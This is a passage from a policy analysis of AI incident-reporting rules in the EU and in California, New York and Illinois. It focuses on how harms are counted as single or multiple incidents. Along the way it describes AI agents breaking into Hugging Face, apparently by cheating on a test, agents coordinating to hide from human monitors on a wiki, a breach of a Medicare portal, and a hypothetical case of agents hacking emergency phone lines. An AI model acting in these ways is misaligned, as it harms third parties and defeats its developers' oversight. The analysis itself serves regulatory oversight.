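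Article 55, which already applies, requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group. The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines in days for these reports.

| Harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (the Code) |
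|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement that is also a serious incident | 2 days | no separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | no separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

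Under Article 73, the reporting period can start when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. If ten organisations use the same faulty system, there may be ten such dates. Treating the ten cases as one incident suggests a single deadline counted from the earliest date, which could pass before the provider has heard from the other nine organisations. Under the Code, the period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI knew this by July 21, 2026, when it announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a five-day deadline would have expired by July 26.

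Under the Code, a developer may include several similar serious incidents in the report on the first one if they happen "within the reporting timelines" and the developer meets the first one's deadlines. After the initial report, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. On a generous reading, a developer could report all the serious incidents caused by the same fault together until it fixes the fault.

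This saves paperwork, but it may also delay the report of a death. Say a developer learns on June 1 that its model has seriously harmed someone's health, and on June 3 that the same fault has killed someone else. It would normally have to report the death by June 13. If it adds the death to the first report, the wording seems to let it wait until June 16. The drafters can hardly have wanted that, and a careful developer would still report the death by June 13.

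More importantly, the rule combines only incidents that are already serious. Developers must also report patterns connected with a serious incident, including totals of near misses, but they don't have to report small harms, however many there are, if none is serious.

Under the Code, a developer gives the start and end dates of the incident, or its best approximation of them. It describes the chain of events separately, so the start date need not go back to the root cause. For the Hugging Face break-in, the note that an agent left for others in May could be part of the chain of events, with the incident starting in July. The end date is also separate from the date of resolution, which depends on the developer having taken corrective measures. If the billing agent's provider had to report under the Code, it could give the day of the last wrong charge as the end date and still have to send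 updates while it paid refunds.

The Commission published a template for these reports on November 4, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says one would expect the template to have a clear field marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. Without that field, an official who receives two reports might not know whether they describe one incident or two.

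Who receives the reports also affects whether anyone can connect them. Under Article 73, reports normally go to national authorities, which must pass them on to the Commission. Under the amended Act, as published on EUR-Lex, the Commission's AI Office will receive them directly if the same company built both the model and the high-risk system, with some exceptions. An office that sees reports from every country is much more likely to notice that they share a fault.

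### "A single incident" in California

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models, which it calls frontier models, to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

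Two of the four therefore depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The law defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, arising from "a single incident". The model must also have done one of a few things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

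To see the effect of those three words, suppose ambulance services in ten cities each use an agent to manage emergency calls overnight without supervision. All ten agents use the same frontier model, which has learned to keep queues short regardless of the consequences. Each agent hacks into its city's phone system and blocks new calls, and six people in each city die waiting for help. This happens in five cities on one night and in the other five on the next.

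| A single incident is | Incidents | Deaths in each | More than 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the fault in the model | 1 | 60 | Yes |
| a night | 2 | 30 | No |
| a deployment | 10 | 6 | No |
| a victim | 60 | 1 | No |

The 60 deaths pass the threshold only if all the harm from one fault counts as one incident. A judge who followed the Pennsylvania shootings case and focused on the developer's own carelessness could well count one incident. Under New York's insurance test, there would probably be ten, because the blocked lines in one city did not cause those in the next. Neither approach would bind a court interpreting SB 53, but they show how differently its wording could be read.

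The developer might still have to report the deaths as a loss of control, since one death is enough for that. But "loss of control" is hard to define, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) observe in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The developer could argue that no control was lost, because the ambulance services had switched the agents on and could have switched them off at any time.

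If the agents had instead done $150 million of damage in each of the ten cities and hurt nobody, the $1.5 billion total would pass the threshold only if the damage counted as one incident. The loss-of-control category wouldn't apply in either case, because it requires death or injury.

SB 53 therefore reverses the usual incentive. When Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own incident totals, a low count looks better. Under SB 53, a developer that wants to avoid reporting would argue for a high count, since each incident would then be too small to require a report. The phrase "single incident" also affects what developers prepare for, because the law's planning requirements use the same definition of catastrophic risk. A harm that kills people one at a time, in unconnected homes, is unlikely ever to arise from a single incident.

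### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the beginning of 2027. Arnold and Llerena report that both laws define a critical safety incident the same way California's does, so the 60 deaths should raise the same question in all three states.

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. A shorter deadline gets information to officials sooner but leaves less time to find out that separate events belong together. After 72 hours, the developer in the ambulance example might have heard from only two cities and know of 12 deaths.

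This would matter less if a developer could send a first report on two cities and expand it later. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date of the event and a short summary. A single date doesn't fit harm that built up over weeks well, and an official may not be able to tell from a short summary whether a second report concerns the same fault.

### OpenAI's two reports to the Commission

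OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in and the German wiki episode to the European Commission, though it may not have been legally required to report either.

The argument that the break-in was reportable rests mainly on the Code, which lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to report them. The Commission's guidelines also include such breaches among serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act did require a report, but warn that the Act may not cover future incidents.

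The argument against a duty to report is that the Act's four harms do not include a cyberattack as such. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and the damage to Hugging Face's property was arguably not serious. Fischer and Presta therefore consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) can't settle the question. They state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

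The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains a second objection. Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an unreleased internal research model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use only for research before placing them on the market.

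How incidents are counted could decide whether the law covers the unreleased model's conduct. OpenAI named two models in its July account, GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased one. If each model's conduct is a separate incident, the unreleased model's part might fall outside the law even if Sol's falls inside it. If the break-in is one incident and a released model took part, OpenAI would have to describe everything that happened, including what the unreleased model did. The second reading seems better, because the agents worked together and an account of only some of them would make little sense. However, it would not help bring the incident under the law if every model involved was unreleased. That is a serious gap, since developers often run their most capable models internally first, with fewer safeguards.

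The case for reporting the wiki episode is weaker. The nearest category is serious harm to property, but volunteers could delete the agents' pages. The Commission's draft on high-risk systems doesn't apply directly, but its test suggests that a site must lose its intended use, and that it also matters whether anyone can restore it. No single edit comes close to meeting that test. All the edits together made DseWiki much less useful for a few weeks, which probably doesn't meet it either. One could count the partial outage at Wikimedia as part of the incident, but nobody has shown that the agents caused it. On this evidence, OpenAI seems to have reported more than the Act required, though it hasn't said publicly which duty it was reporting under.

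The American state laws probably covered neither episode. Only the fourth kind of critical safety incident, deception, plausibly fits, and Arnold and Llerena go through its conditions for the break-in. The agents may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass a test with stolen answers, or they may simply have used every means available. The test was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company, so the condition about the test's design is arguably met. The hardest condition to meet is a material increase in catastrophic risk, because an attack with limited losses and no injuries is far less severe than one that kills 50 people.

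The wiki agents' messages about hiding from human monitors are better evidence of deception. But they don't make the last condition easier to meet, because it requires a risk of a single catastrophic incident. Evidence that agents will do a little harm in thousands of places would not be enough by itself. Fischer and Presta find that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the states' definition.

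The Commission has followed up on both reports. In September, spokesperson Thomas Regnier said incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. The Commission can now fine a developer for supplying incomplete information as well as for breaking the main rules. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office later judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

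### Federal measures in the United States

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken into someone else's systems. In October 2026, after news of Anthropic's false visa applications, the White House demanded that AI companies disclose such incidents immediately. Immediate disclosure would work well for a break-in, where the victim needs to act, but less well for the visa forms, because each one might look like a minor error.

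Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Auditors with access to a company's records could find patterns that would not be visible in individual reports.

Developers have often delayed reporting incidents when left to decide for themselves. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and it did so by emailing a general inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation. A system of initial and final reports, like the one in the Code, would have let it do that.

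### The cost of reporting small events

The argument for a high threshold is that regulators can read only so many reports. The Commission's draft describes the limit to serious incidents as a filter that keeps authorities from receiving a flow of information that requires no action. An official who spent ten minutes on each of the 14,666 edits in the wiki dataset would need about 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and would learn very little from most of them.

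But most of that burden comes from treating each edit as an incident. A report on the whole episode could fit on a few pages, and so could a report on the billing agent's 24,000 wrong charges. Lowering the threshold adds little work as long as similar events share a report, but separate reports would overwhelm developers. The Code lets developers combine incidents only when each one is already serious, even though small incidents are far more common and combining them would save far more work.

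Excluding small events can also leave large total harms unreported. The billing agent's error could go unreported under all four laws, although it costs customers almost €1 million. Harm to mental health is a more worrying example. The ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania did not necessarily become ill because of ChatGPT. If a model probably did cause serious harm to some of them, each case could be reportable under the Code, and the developer could combine similar cases. California's definition would hardly ever apply, however many cases there were, because the cases do not arise from a single incident.

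Arnold and Llerena argue that the states could require reports on many more kinds of event, because the reports are so short, and keep the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. They also favour periodic reports for less urgent events, and would let companies combine and anonymise them. Periodic totals would suit gradual harm well, since a regulator could compare one quarter with the next. Anonymity would make incidents harder to count, because if two companies report a similar fault without naming the model, an official can't tell whether they have the same problem or two different ones.

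A broader duty would still depend on someone noticing the harm. To make that more likely, the Code requires developers to review police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report problems. The harm to the wiki might still have gone unreported, because its moderator had no obvious reason to contact OpenAI about what looked like spam.
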